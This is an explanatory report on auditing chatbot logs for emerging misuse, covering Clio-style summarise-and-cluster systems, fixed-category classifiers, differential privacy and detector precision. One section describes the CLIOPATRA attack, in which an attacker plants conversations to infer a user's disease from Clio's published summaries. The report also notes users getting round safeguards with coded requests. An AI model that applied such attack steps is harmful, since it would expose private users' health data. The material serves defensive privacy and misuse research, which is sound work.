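In a 2026 pilot, three outside groups used the system for their own studies: Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR's sample came from the coding tool Claude Code, and the other two from Claude.ai. The researchers received only descriptions, categories and counts.

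The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. The Oxford group found that users tended to push back in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI. To check these estimates, it compared Claude's judgements with known completion times from an earlier study of developers and found a correlation.

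Few questions allow a check like METR's. Results depend heavily on how a researcher words a question, and a poor wording is hard to notice if nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's staff reword their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude data.

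For example, the question "What did the user want written?" works well on a collection full of stories. In the homework chatbot's log, many pupils want an explanation, not a text, but the model would still name a text for each pupil.

Anthropic staff reviewed every open-ended group before sharing it, and withheld or edited some. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the amounts:

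| Research group | Groups removed or edited | Conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question, which Anthropic removed completely because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic shared most of the groups that described misuse but withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. This precaution is sensible because the results are public, but an outside auditor of coded requests would want to study those methods and would need more access than the pilot gave.

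### Why group names and sizes can mislead

Anthropic's appendix also warns about several ways to misread the results. The first is that a model will answer almost any question, even when the conversation gives no basis for an answer. Suppose the school asks which rule each pupil is trying to break, but pupils are trying to break a rule in only 200 of 10,000 conversations. The model will name a rule for all 10,000. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

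The descriptions also tend to exaggerate, because the model is instructed to slightly prefer groups that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff looking for leads, but it makes the names sound worse than the typical conversation. In one of Anthropic's examples, legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". An auditor should therefore check some of the conversations in a group before quoting its name as a finding.

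Two runs on the same data will also produce different groups. A small example shows how k-means can cause this. Suppose that three summaries lie on a line:

| Position | Summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | The user wanted an explanation of fractions |
| 4 | The user wanted an explanation of fractions, then a test |
| 8 | The user wanted a test on fractions |

Suppose the program has to make two groups. If it places its first centres at 0 and 4, it groups the middle summary with the test. If it starts at 4 and 8, it groups the middle summary with the explanation. Both results are stable and equally good by the algorithm's measure, but tests make up two-thirds of the summaries in the first and one-third in the second.

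The sizes of groups are also unreliable. The model may describe one activity in several ways and so split it into several groups, and Anthropic merges groups that are too small to show. Each conversation belongs to only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. An auditor who ran Clio in March and again in May could mistake a change in how conversations were grouped for a change in how people used the model. Anthropic advises using classifiers with fixed categories to measure prevalence, and open-ended groups to learn what each category contains. By that advice, Stanford's "over half" would need to come from asking the model to choose among fixed categories.

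The published accuracy figures come from questions about the topic of a conversation. Anthropic warns against citing them for questions about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions, which are harder to judge. The Oxford study depends on questions of this harder kind.

### Sorting messages into fixed categories

In OpenAI's usage studies, researchers first define the categories, and a language model then sorts the messages into them. A 2025 working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard drew on 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, 49% of messages were "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40% were "doing" (having the model produce something) and 11% were "expressing" (neither).

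OpenAI has published the instructions for these classifiers with the data dictionary for Signals, its regular release of usage figures. Each classifier reads one user message and the earlier part of the conversation. One set of instructions is for classifying whether the message is likely to be part of somebody's work, and another is for assigning it one of 24 topics, which OpenAI combines into seven.

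Because the instructions are public, others can apply the same categories to other logs. Ma and colleagues applied them to the Australian part of WildChat. They also read 100 conversations that mention Australian matters, such as housing or immigration, and created new categories for conversations of this kind. On a random sample of 100 conversations, the model and human annotators agreed well on the new categories (kappa 0.715).

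Fixed categories let researchers compare months. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, while help with coding has fallen to 4.6%. Rijo also reports, in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026), that the share of work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

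These falls do not show that people use AI less for coding or work. Signals leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for coding and other multi-step tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Some work has probably moved to a part of the log that Signals doesn't count. New users with other interests could also have lowered the share.

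Classifying one conversation at a time also has limits. "Make this sound more polite" could be about a job or a neighbour, and the user's other conversations may show which. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) classified each conversation by area of life, and its classifier improved substantially when it also received a summary of the same user's other conversations. Its reliability was still only moderate, though no worse than in similar studies.

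Giving each conversation a single label can also hide some of what the user asked for. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the study of donated histories, classified the intent of every user message and then kept the most common label for the conversation. This suits a general survey, but a conversation in which a pupil asks five questions about volcanoes and then requests an essay would count as "asking".

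The main problem with using these categories to find new misuse is that they don't include it. OpenAI's scheme would probably put a request to install quizghost under how-to advice and a "lemonade" request under writing, so an increase in either kind of request would look like ordinary growth in its category.

Small categories are also difficult to see in published figures. The first Signals release used 100,000 messages a month, merged rare work activities into an "other" category, and rounded shares to a tenth of a percentage point. A category below 0.05% would therefore appear as zero, even though it could contain over a million messages a day on a service that receives 2.5 billion. The latest release is more detailed, with 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), but a list of work activities still has no category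 for misuse.

### Which method finds what

The table compares the methods on the three targets of an audit, using the examples from the school.

| Target | Corpus methods | Summarise-and-cluster system | Fixed categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging misuse (quizghost) | Find the new name quickly, but miss misuse described in ordinary words | Finds the activity once enough people take part, but may hide the name | Count it under an existing category |
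| Coded request ("lemonade") | Find the code through its odd neighbours or its use after refusals | May find the purpose, but hides the code | Count it as writing |
| User intent (practice tests) | Count known phrases, but miss rewordings | Groups rewordings, but gives unreliable sizes | Measure it well if the category exists |

All of these methods require the auditor to decide something in advance. An auditor using fixed categories must list the possible answers, and so must already know what to look for. Clio requires only a question, but the question determines what the summaries contain. If the question is about the task, the summaries will probably not mention that forty pupils all began with the same odd sentence. Tamkin and colleagues note that an analyst could ask about the user's prompting style instead. Keyness requires only a reference corpus, but it leaves more for a person to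 judge at the end.

Clio handles paraphrase much better. It can even group requests in different languages, because the model writes all its summaries in English. But the summaries lose the original wording, including disguised spellings, templates and code words.

Word counts are the easiest results to reproduce, because anyone with the same text and the same rules for splitting it into words will get the same numbers. Clio's results vary because k-means may start from different centres and the model's wording changes from run to run. Tamkin and colleagues publish the instructions but not the number of groups, since abusers could use it to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Fixed categories fall in between, because outsiders can reuse OpenAI's instructions but a different model may sort some messages differently. Outsiders can't reproduce any of these results for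 a provider's private log without access to the text. WildChat would allow a fair comparison, because anyone can run all the methods on it and read the conversations behind each result.

The difference is largest for rare cases. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Suppose that six pupils ask about markmole, the rival cheating program, and Clio puts all six conversations in a group of 100 about phones and apps. The model that names the group reads 50 of the 100 summaries, so it will read about three of the six. Its instructions require a name that fits most of the summaries, so the name will not mention cheating. A list of new words that at least two accounts have used would include "markmole" on the first day.

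A single dangerous request in ordinary words would not appear on that list or form its own group. The concern ratings suit this case better because the model rates each conversation individually. Staff with the right access could sort conversations by rating and read the highest-rated ones.

### Using the methods together

Researchers already combine word-based methods with language models. To find out which tasks people bring to WildChat, *Trust No Bot* (2024) first removed conversations with duplicate openings. It then fitted a topic model to 10,000 conversations to find topics, which are sets of words that tend to occur in the same texts. The researchers read 300 conversations drawn from these topics, which ensured that they saw varied examples, and wrote a list of tasks. GPT-4 then applied the list to 5,000 conversations.

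An audit for misuse can follow a similar order:

1. Count words and word sequences. Enter templates in the register and keep one copy of each, then list new words and keywords with the number of accounts behind them.
2. Run a summarise-and-cluster system on a random sample of what remains, with questions that allow the answer "nothing notable".
3. Use the results of each method to guide the other.
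4. Read samples of conversations, and write definitions for the categories that matter.
5. Have a classifier apply these categories to a large random sample, check it against human readers, and report shares of users as well as of conversations.

Counting comes first because it takes little compute and templates would otherwise distort the groups. A prompt that a script sent 200,000 times could fill hundreds of groups and push rarer activities into the remaining ones.

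The auditor can also do the third step in reverse. Clio can start from a text search, so the auditor can select every conversation that contains "quizghost" and use Clio to group only those. The groups might show that some pupils want to install the program, others want to know whether teachers can detect it, and a few want to sell it. Finding this out from a concordance of several thousand lines would take much longer.

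The auditor can also work in the other direction, starting with a suspicious group and calculating keyness for the pupils' own words in it. Suppose pupils typed 3,000 words in the group about phones and apps, including 60 of the week's 120 uses of "quizghost". The other 60 are spread over the remaining 1,997,000 words.

log ratio = log₂((60 / 3,000) / (60 / 1,997,000)) ≈ 9.4

The word "quizghost" is over 600 times as frequent in the group as outside it, so it will be near the top of the list. The calculation also shows that the group contains only half of the word's uses, so an auditor who relied on the group's size would have underestimated the interest in quizghost. The auditor can now search the whole log for the word.

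This step requires access to the text. Authorised staff at a provider can open the conversations behind a group, but the outside researchers in the 2026 pilot could not. An outsider could ask the provider to run the comparison and release only words that many accounts had used, but this would hide the newest words.

The fifth step produces numbers that an auditor can compare from month to month and with other information about the same users. For example, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked the results of automatic classifiers, run on the conversations of heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, to the same people's survey answers.

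Categories go out of date as users find new things to do. The classifier should therefore have an "other" category, and the auditor should regularly repeat the counting and grouping on the conversations in it. At the school, a list of categories from March might cover quizghost but not a program that appears in May. The classifier would put some of the new requests under "other", where they would make up a larger share than in the full log. It would put others in existing categories such as phones and apps, so the auditor should also keep running the list of new words on the whole log.

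## Protecting users while counting and publishing

An auditor looking for new misuse wants to see words that only a few people use, but privacy rules hide them. At the school, the most useful word in a week's list may be "markmole", the name of a new cheating program that six pupils asked the homework chatbot about. A rule that hides any word with fewer than 25 users removes it, along with the surname of a teacher whom one pupil complained about and the name of a medicine that another pupil takes. Software can't reliably tell the three apart, because all of them are just rare words.

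### The legal tests

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a chat log is personal data if someone can identify the people in it. The provider then needs a purpose and a legal basis for using the log, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The regulation does not cover anonymous data, so a provider that wants to publish results needs to know what counts as anonymous.

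The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, has drafted an answer. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data that meet three criteria are safely anonymous:

| Criterion | Meaning | A school report that would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| No isolation | No combination of details belongs to only one person | A table with a row for each pupil, listing every rare word the pupil typed |
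| No linkage | Nobody can match the data to information about the same person elsewhere | A quoted prompt that the pupil also posted online |
| No inference | Nobody can use the data to learn something specific and meaningful about one person | "All nine members of the chess club asked for an essay" |

Data that fail a criterion are not automatically personal, but the provider must analyse them further. The protection fails if an attack succeeds against even one person in the dataset, provided the attacker can tell which result is right. In one of the EDPB's examples, somebody correctly infers one employee's salary but can't tell whose, and the board does not count this as a violation.

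Producing anonymous figures from a log uses personal data, so it also needs a legal basis. The EDPB presumes that the original basis covers this step if it is part of the same activity and serves the same purposes. Retention limits still apply to the original log after the provider publishes anonymous figures.

These tests may still change. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). The law firm SKW Schwarz (2026) notes that EU negotiations over the Digital Omnibus, a package of legal changes, have also dealt with the concept of personal data.

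### Minimum group sizes

The simplest protection is an aggregation threshold, the number of users or conversations a group must contain before the provider shows it. With a threshold of 25 pupils, the school could publish that 400 pupils asked about volcanoes, but nothing about quizghost for the week when 11 pupils typed the name.

A threshold on users protects people better than a threshold on conversations. That same week, one pupil typed "quizghost" 110 times. If each use was in a separate conversation, the word would pass a threshold of 25 conversations, even though nearly all of them came from one person.

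Readers can also undo a threshold by subtraction. In another of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that the company has six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 together. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. In Anthropic's example from chat data, if a group of 100 conversations is 70% "low" and 29% "medium" in frustration, the one remaining conversation must be "high". Anthropic treats this as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person. A provider can prevent subtraction by hiding more figures, but the auditor then loses those figures too.

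A threshold on group size also doesn't restrict what a group's description contains. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this by generating 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planting "canaries" in about 60% of the conversations. A canary is a unique string, such as a fake email address, that reveals a leak if it appears in the published results. Software grouped the conversations and described each group by quoting typical examples. Of the 52 groups that contained canaries, 50 had at least one in their published description.

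Mehta then published only groups of at least 25 conversations and ran a filter over the descriptions to remove identifiers. No canaries leaked, but this is weaker evidence of protection than it seems because the filter's search patterns included the canaries' format. Mehta also did not test the threshold and the filter separately. The threshold alone would probably have let many leaks through, since a description that quotes a user exposes the quotation no matter how large the group is.

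The experiment is more informative about how much data the threshold removes. The number of published groups fell from 54 to 32, a loss of 41%, but the remaining groups contained 1,699 of the 1,835 canaries. Because Mehta planted the canaries at random, this suggests that the groups the threshold removed were small and together held only about 7% of the conversations.

This loss hardly matters for questions about common uses. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) compared two ways of measuring which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, and found that classifying whole groups of conversations gave results similar to classifying each conversation. However, an auditor looking for markmole needs the small groups.

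Keyword lists also carry less risk than concordances, because a list of frequent words rarely identifies anyone. A concordance consists entirely of quotations, so it is the corpus method least suited to publication.

### Differential privacy

How much a threshold protects somebody depends on what the reader already knows. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever the reader knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, define it for two logs, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A procedure M satisfies the guarantee if, for every set of possible results E:

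Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result. If ε is 0.1, including the conversation can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to about 2.7 times when ε is 1 and 148 times when ε is 5. δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceeding that limit.

The usual way to meet the guarantee is to add random noise to each count. If 40 conversations mention quizghost, the school might publish 41 or 38. A teacher who knew about 39 of those conversations still couldn't tell whether a particular pupil had written the fortieth.

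The EDPB's draft uses similar reasoning in its test for inference. The test allows a provider to compare what people could infer about a person from the published data with what they could infer if that person's records had been left out. If the conclusion is the same both times, it doesn't depend on that person's data.

### How Urania works

Urania, developed at Google, is a summarise-and-cluster system with a differential privacy guarantee. It works in four steps:

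1. As in Clio, the program computes an embedding of a short summary of each conversation.
2. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centres of the groups, and the program assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that are too small. In the remaining groups, a language model reads a sample of the conversations and chooses up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. The program counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the highest.
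4. A language model writes a name and description for each group. It sees only the keywords that the third step selected.

Each use of the private data adds to the total privacy loss, ε. The total is the sum of the ε values for finding the centres, measuring the group sizes, counting the keywords and, if it also used private data, making the keyword list. The fourth step does not increase ε because it uses only results that already have the guarantee.

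Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its summaries with those of a simplified copy of Clio, which has no such guarantee. "Topic coverage" is the share of topics in the copy's summaries that Urania's summaries also covered. The totals below include 1 for group sizes and 1 for making the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topic coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 0.907 |
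| Very low privacy | 17 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 14 | 0.461 |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 5 | 0.078 |

At its strictest privacy setting, Urania missed over nine-tenths of the topics and produced 300 groups, compared with about 3,700 at the loosest. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the private grouping step, which finds fewer usable centres as the noise increases. Even the strictest setting allows one conversation to make a result up to 148 times as likely, though the typical effect could be far smaller.

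Language models that compared the two kinds of summary nevertheless chose Urania's in 62–70% of cases. This is weak evidence of quality. When a model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may favor broad categories because they seem comprehensive. For instance, when one user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the copy of Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

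### What the noise hides

The word "Russian" may have disappeared because it wasn't on the list of permitted keywords. Rare words that are on the list can also be lost in the noise.

One conversation can add 1 to as many as five keyword counts, so the noise has to hide all five changes together. Urania therefore divides ε by five for each count. The probability that the noise equals x is proportional to e^(−(ε/5)|x|). If ε for the keyword counts is 1, as in the strictest setting, the standard deviation is:

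√(2e^(−0.2)) / (1 − e^(−0.2)) ≈ 7.1

Here is what this noise does to three words:

| Word | Conversations that contain it | Typical published count |
|---|---|---|
| A common topic | 12,000 | 11,993 to 12,007 |
| A new cheating program | 12 | 5 to 19 |
| A word that nobody used | 0 | −7 to 7 |

The count for the common word barely changes. The name of the new cheating program is hard to distinguish from a word nobody used, since an unused word has about a 5% chance of a published count of 12 or more. If nobody had used any of the 200 keywords, about ten of them would still have published counts of 12 or more.

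A new code word is harder to count because it must first be on the list. Liu and colleagues test several ways of making the list. In one, a language model suggests three to five keywords for each conversation, and a private selection step keeps the words that enough conversations share. If ε is 1, δ is 0.00001 and each conversation supplies five keywords, the paper's formula requires a noisy count above 55 for a word to be kept. A word that the model suggested for 12 conversations would pass about once in 13,000 attempts.

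A language model then cuts several thousand remaining words to about 200. "Quizghost" would be unlikely to make the list even if it passed the selection step, because the model picks words that represent common topics. "Lemonade" could make the list as a drink, but the output would not show that it meant an essay. A code word that isn't on the list cannot appear in the final descriptions, however many pupils use it. Liu and colleagues call updating the list to capture emerging topics an open problem.

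### One conversation or one user

Urania's guarantee covers one conversation, but people usually have many. If a user has m conversations, the protection for that user weakens from ε to m × ε, as *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (2026) explains for a similar case. For a pupil with 20 conversations in a log released at ε = 1, the guarantee is only ε = 20. It would allow that pupil's conversations to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 485 million, which is no protection in practice.

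Repeated releases have the same effect. If the school publishes new figures at ε = 1 every week for 40 weeks, a pupil with one conversation a week also ends up at ε = 40.

In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) limits each user's total contribution. Each conversation can add at most 1 point in total across concepts such as "help with online tests". The program adds up a user's points and, if they exceed a cap B, scales them down to B. With a cap of 5, a pupil with 110 conversations about online tests contributes 5 points, while a pupil with three contributes 3.

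The amount of noise then depends on the cap, not on how much anyone writes. In one version of the method, the noise has a standard deviation of √2 × B/ε, where B is the cap. At ε = 1, that is about 7.1 for a cap of 5 and 1.4 for a cap of 1. A low cap also suits an audit because it keeps one pupil's heavy use from being mistaken for a trend.

Razeghi's concepts stay the same across releases, so an auditor can compare them from month to month, which is difficult with Urania's groups. However, the provider must choose the concepts without looking at the protected text, so a code word that first appears in that text cannot become a concept. Requests that use it will count under whichever existing concepts seem to fit.

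### Finding new words under a guarantee

Differential privacy can work without a fixed list of words. Google needed to find words missing from the vocabulary of Gboard, its phone keyboard, without collecting what people typed. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe a method that builds words one letter at a time in *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard*.

Suppose the server has found that many people type words beginning with "COV". It then queries a new set of phones for the next character. A phone whose user typed "COVID-19" sends only "COVI", and it randomises its answer so that no single report is reliable. With half a million phones for each letter, the random errors average out and the server can identify the common beginnings. It keeps up to 10,000 of them and queries other phones for the next letter.

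The search covered 60 days of typing by 15 million users of American English. It found trendy words such as "dragonborn" and informal spellings such as "srry" and "Soooooo". Auditors hope to find respellings like these in prompt logs, so the method could in principle find disguised words too.

The method finds only common words. Those it found made up only 16.8% of all uses of words outside the vocabulary. A word that appeared fewer than 45 times among the contributions had at most a 5% chance of being in the results. That threshold is low for a user base as large as Gboard's, but a code word used at only one school would never reach it.

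The guarantee was strong for each word (ε = 0.315) but did not cover each user. By the calculation for repeated contributions, a user who contributed the maximum of 60 words would have a much weaker guarantee of ε = 60 × 0.315 = 18.9. Google has since introduced another method, which *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) presents as offering more transparency about how the company handles the data.

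### An attack on published summaries

Clio combines several imperfect protections instead of using differential privacy: a language model leaves out personal details, thresholds hide small groups, and another model checks the descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could get past all of them. Kairouz also worked on Urania.

The imagined attacker wants to know which disease a particular person discussed with the chatbot. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker can't see other people's conversations, but can open accounts, add conversations to the log and read the published summaries. The added conversations can also help a group reach its minimum size.

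Annamalai and colleagues ran the attack on a local copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system. They used 100 artificial medical conversations as targets and placed each among 1,000 conversations from WildChat. When the copy used Claude models, the most successful version of the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guesses based only on the person's age, gender and symptom.

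In another version, the attacker answered only when a published summary matched the target and named a disease. With Claude models, the attacker answered for 17% of the targets and was right every time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from the same attack on a copy that used Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not designed the instructions. Claude models protected users considerably better, but not completely.

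By the EDPB's reasoning, the cautious version of the attack is more serious than its lower success rate suggests. An attacker who is right every time in a small number of cases has identified people, whereas one who is right 39% of the time but can't tell when may not have identified anyone.

Larger logs made the attack harder. When the attacker knew five symptoms instead of one, the cautious version of the attack gave an answer for 26% of the targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Both answers at the largest size, out of 100 targets, were correct. Two cases are too few to estimate the risk precisely, but they show that a large log doesn't protect everyone.

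The automatic privacy check did not help. In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues had language models rate the privacy of 163 group descriptions from which the researchers had recovered a disease. The models rated none unacceptable and gave over half the top score of 5. Their explanations cited the absence of names and how common details like age and gender are. Although each detail was harmless by itself, the combination pointed to one person.

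Adding noise protected users more. Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania in which the permitted keywords were the diseases themselves, which is the worst case for privacy. With Claude models and ε = 25, only 48% of the cautious attacker's answers were right. An ε of 25 gives almost no protection in theory, but the attacker could no longer be sure whether a disease in a description was real or a product of the noise. At ε = 50, the share of right answers rose to 65%.

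Annamalai and colleagues tried the attack only on artificial targets, with Claude models from 2024 and 2025. After they reported it to Anthropic, the company acknowledged the general risk and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering and restricted access.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic commissioned privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users or find other private information in the group descriptions it planned to publish. The specialists had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credit, and Anthropic offered more credit if they needed it.

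They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project with high confidence, because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. The company still plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases. Both changes are reasonable for published data, but they would make it harder for an outsider to notice an unusual tool or a shared code word.

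The audit does not contradict *CLIOPATRA*, because the two tested different attackers. The Imperial specialists worked only from results that Anthropic staff had reviewed by hand, and they had not planted any conversations.

Anthropic judged an attack using planted conversations possible but impractical. The company publishes a study's dates only after the study ends, so an attacker wouldn't know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, fall into a large enough group, and pass automatic and human review. Researchers who take part don't run the system, and staff review their questions.

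Annamalai and colleagues reply that the new programme itself gives some people the necessary knowledge, since researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. They argue that users' privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to plant enough conversations, possibly millions. They note that, according to Anthropic's own reports, malicious actors already send the service very large numbers of conversations.

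Sampling is Anthropic's best argument. Suppose a study includes one in every 1,000 conversations. An attacker would need to send about 49,000 conversations to get 49 planted ones into the sample, and could not raise the target conversation's 0.1% chance of selection. Somebody with 100 conversations about the same illness would have nearly a 10% chance that at least one was sampled, so the heaviest users are the most exposed.

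On this evidence, the published data are probably safe for most users, but a provider can't promise they are safe for everyone. The same specialists could settle more of the disagreement by planting conversations in a test copy before a study and then trying to find them in the results.

### Arrangements that serve both aims

Neither thresholds nor noise can preserve a word that six people used and also hide everything else that six people said. A provider can avoid much of the conflict by giving different people different views of the log. At the school, the arrangement might look like this:

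| Who | What they can see | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | New words, with the number of pupils who used each | Restricted environment, no account names |
| Two trained readers | A few words of context, one line per pupil | An analyst has flagged the word |
| Safeguarding staff | Full conversations and accounts | A reader has found likely misuse and recorded the reason |
| Outside researchers | Groups and counts above a minimum number of pupils | The school has approved the question |
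| The public | Noisy counts of pupils | The total ε stays within a fixed limit |

Once an analyst had flagged "markmole", a reader would see from six short lines that the pupils were asking about online tests. If the new word turned out to be a surname, the reader would stop there, without opening a conversation or seeing who wrote it.

The analysts' list is still personal data, since it will contain surnames, medicines and other private details. The school would need to state the purpose of the audit, limit access to the list and delete it on a fixed date. It should also record each time somebody opens a conversation, so that others can check whether staff are reading only the conversations they flagged.

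Anthropic already separates its safety staff's access to Clio from that of outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the company also passes any groups that reveal misuse to its safety team. But outsiders still can't check what the safety team does with those groups, or look for codes that the descriptions don't mention.

Counting by user helps both aims, because it limits how much one person can add to a result and means that a threshold counts people rather than conversations. It requires an identifier that links each person's conversations, but nobody has to read them. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* linked its records through a user identifier without human review of the conversations. If the school needs only weekly counts, it can replace account names with random codes and change the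 codes every week. Nobody could then use the codes to follow a pupil through the year, so the school couldn't use them to study how individual pupils change.

Differential privacy obscures much less once an auditor knows which suspicious word to count. Suppose an outside researcher reads about markmole on a public forum and asks the school how many pupils have typed the word. Each pupil can change the answer by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of only about 1.4. If no pupil had typed it, the noisy count would reach 6 less than 0.2% of the time, so six pupils would stand out clearly. If the researcher instead asked about the name of a private person whom one pupil had mentioned, the noise would hide that single mention.

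The researcher can ask only a few such questions, since each one uses up part of the total ε. Dividing a total ε of 1 among 100 words would raise the standard deviation of the noise to about 141, which would hide the six pupils. The school could let the researcher test a short list of words at the usual noise level, while its own analysts search for words that nobody outside the school knows yet.

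## Testing whether the audit would have found the misuse

If an audit reports little misuse, the log may contain little, or the audit may have missed most of it. To find out which, the auditor has to measure how much of the real misuse the methods find and how much harmless material they flag.

Recall and precision, the two parts of the F1 score, measure how well an audit finds misuse. Suppose 40 of the school's 1,000 pupils have asked the homework chatbot to write an essay, and a detector flags 50 pupils, 30 of them correctly. Its recall is 75%, because it found 30 of the 40 real cases, and its precision is 60%, because 30 of its 50 flags are correct. Its false-positive rate is 2.1%, because it wrongly flagged 20 of the 960 other pupils.

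### Why rarity ruins precision

Now suppose that 1 conversation in 10,000 on a commercial service is misuse. A detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% reads a million conversations:

| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 90/10,089, or 0.9%. The detector makes a mistake on only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but harmless conversations outnumber misuse by 9,999 to 1. If p is the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then:

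precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The same detector would look excellent in a test where half the examples are misuse:

| Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

For half the flags to be correct at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.009%, or one mistake in about 11,000 harmless conversations.

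Detection is difficult even at a much higher prevalence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict unethical actions by other models, calculates precision for a prevalence of 8%. At that prevalence, no model reached 70% precision while catching at least three quarters of the cases.

A test set in which misuse is artificially common is still good for comparing detectors. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates tools that look for false citations. If 2% of citations are false, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are false alarms. But the tools rank the same by precision at any prevalence, because the ranking depends only on each tool's ratio of recall to false-positive rate. An auditor can therefore use such a test to choose a detector, but not to predict how many false alarms staff will have to read.

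*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends starting from the number of cases that staff can review. The auditor runs the detector on harmless conversations and sets the threshold so that it flags no more of them than the staff can read. If they can read 1,000 per million conversations, the threshold should flag at most 0.1%. This may be impossible if the scores are coarse. Suppose a language model rates conversations from 1 to 5 and gives a 5 to 0.5% of the harmless ones. Flagging only the 5s would still produce 5,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations.

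Precision also depends on what the harmless conversations are like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors on records of AI agents, 2% of which came from agents under attack. One detector's precision was 11.7% when the other records were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all harmless but harder to classify.

Prompt logs contain many such lookalikes. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to carry them out. A person asking whether a suspicious message is genuine pastes in the same words as a fraudster asking to improve it. At a ratio of three to one, a detector that relied on the pasted words alone would be right about a quarter of the time when it flagged a prompt as fraud.

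Auditors should report precision separately for each kind of misuse, because an average can hide a very poor result. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a classifier that sorted AI incident reports into categories had 93% precision in its best categories and 13% in its worst.

False alarms also inflate estimates of prevalence. In the example, the detector flags 1.0089% of conversations, about 101 times the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen formula:

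true share = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

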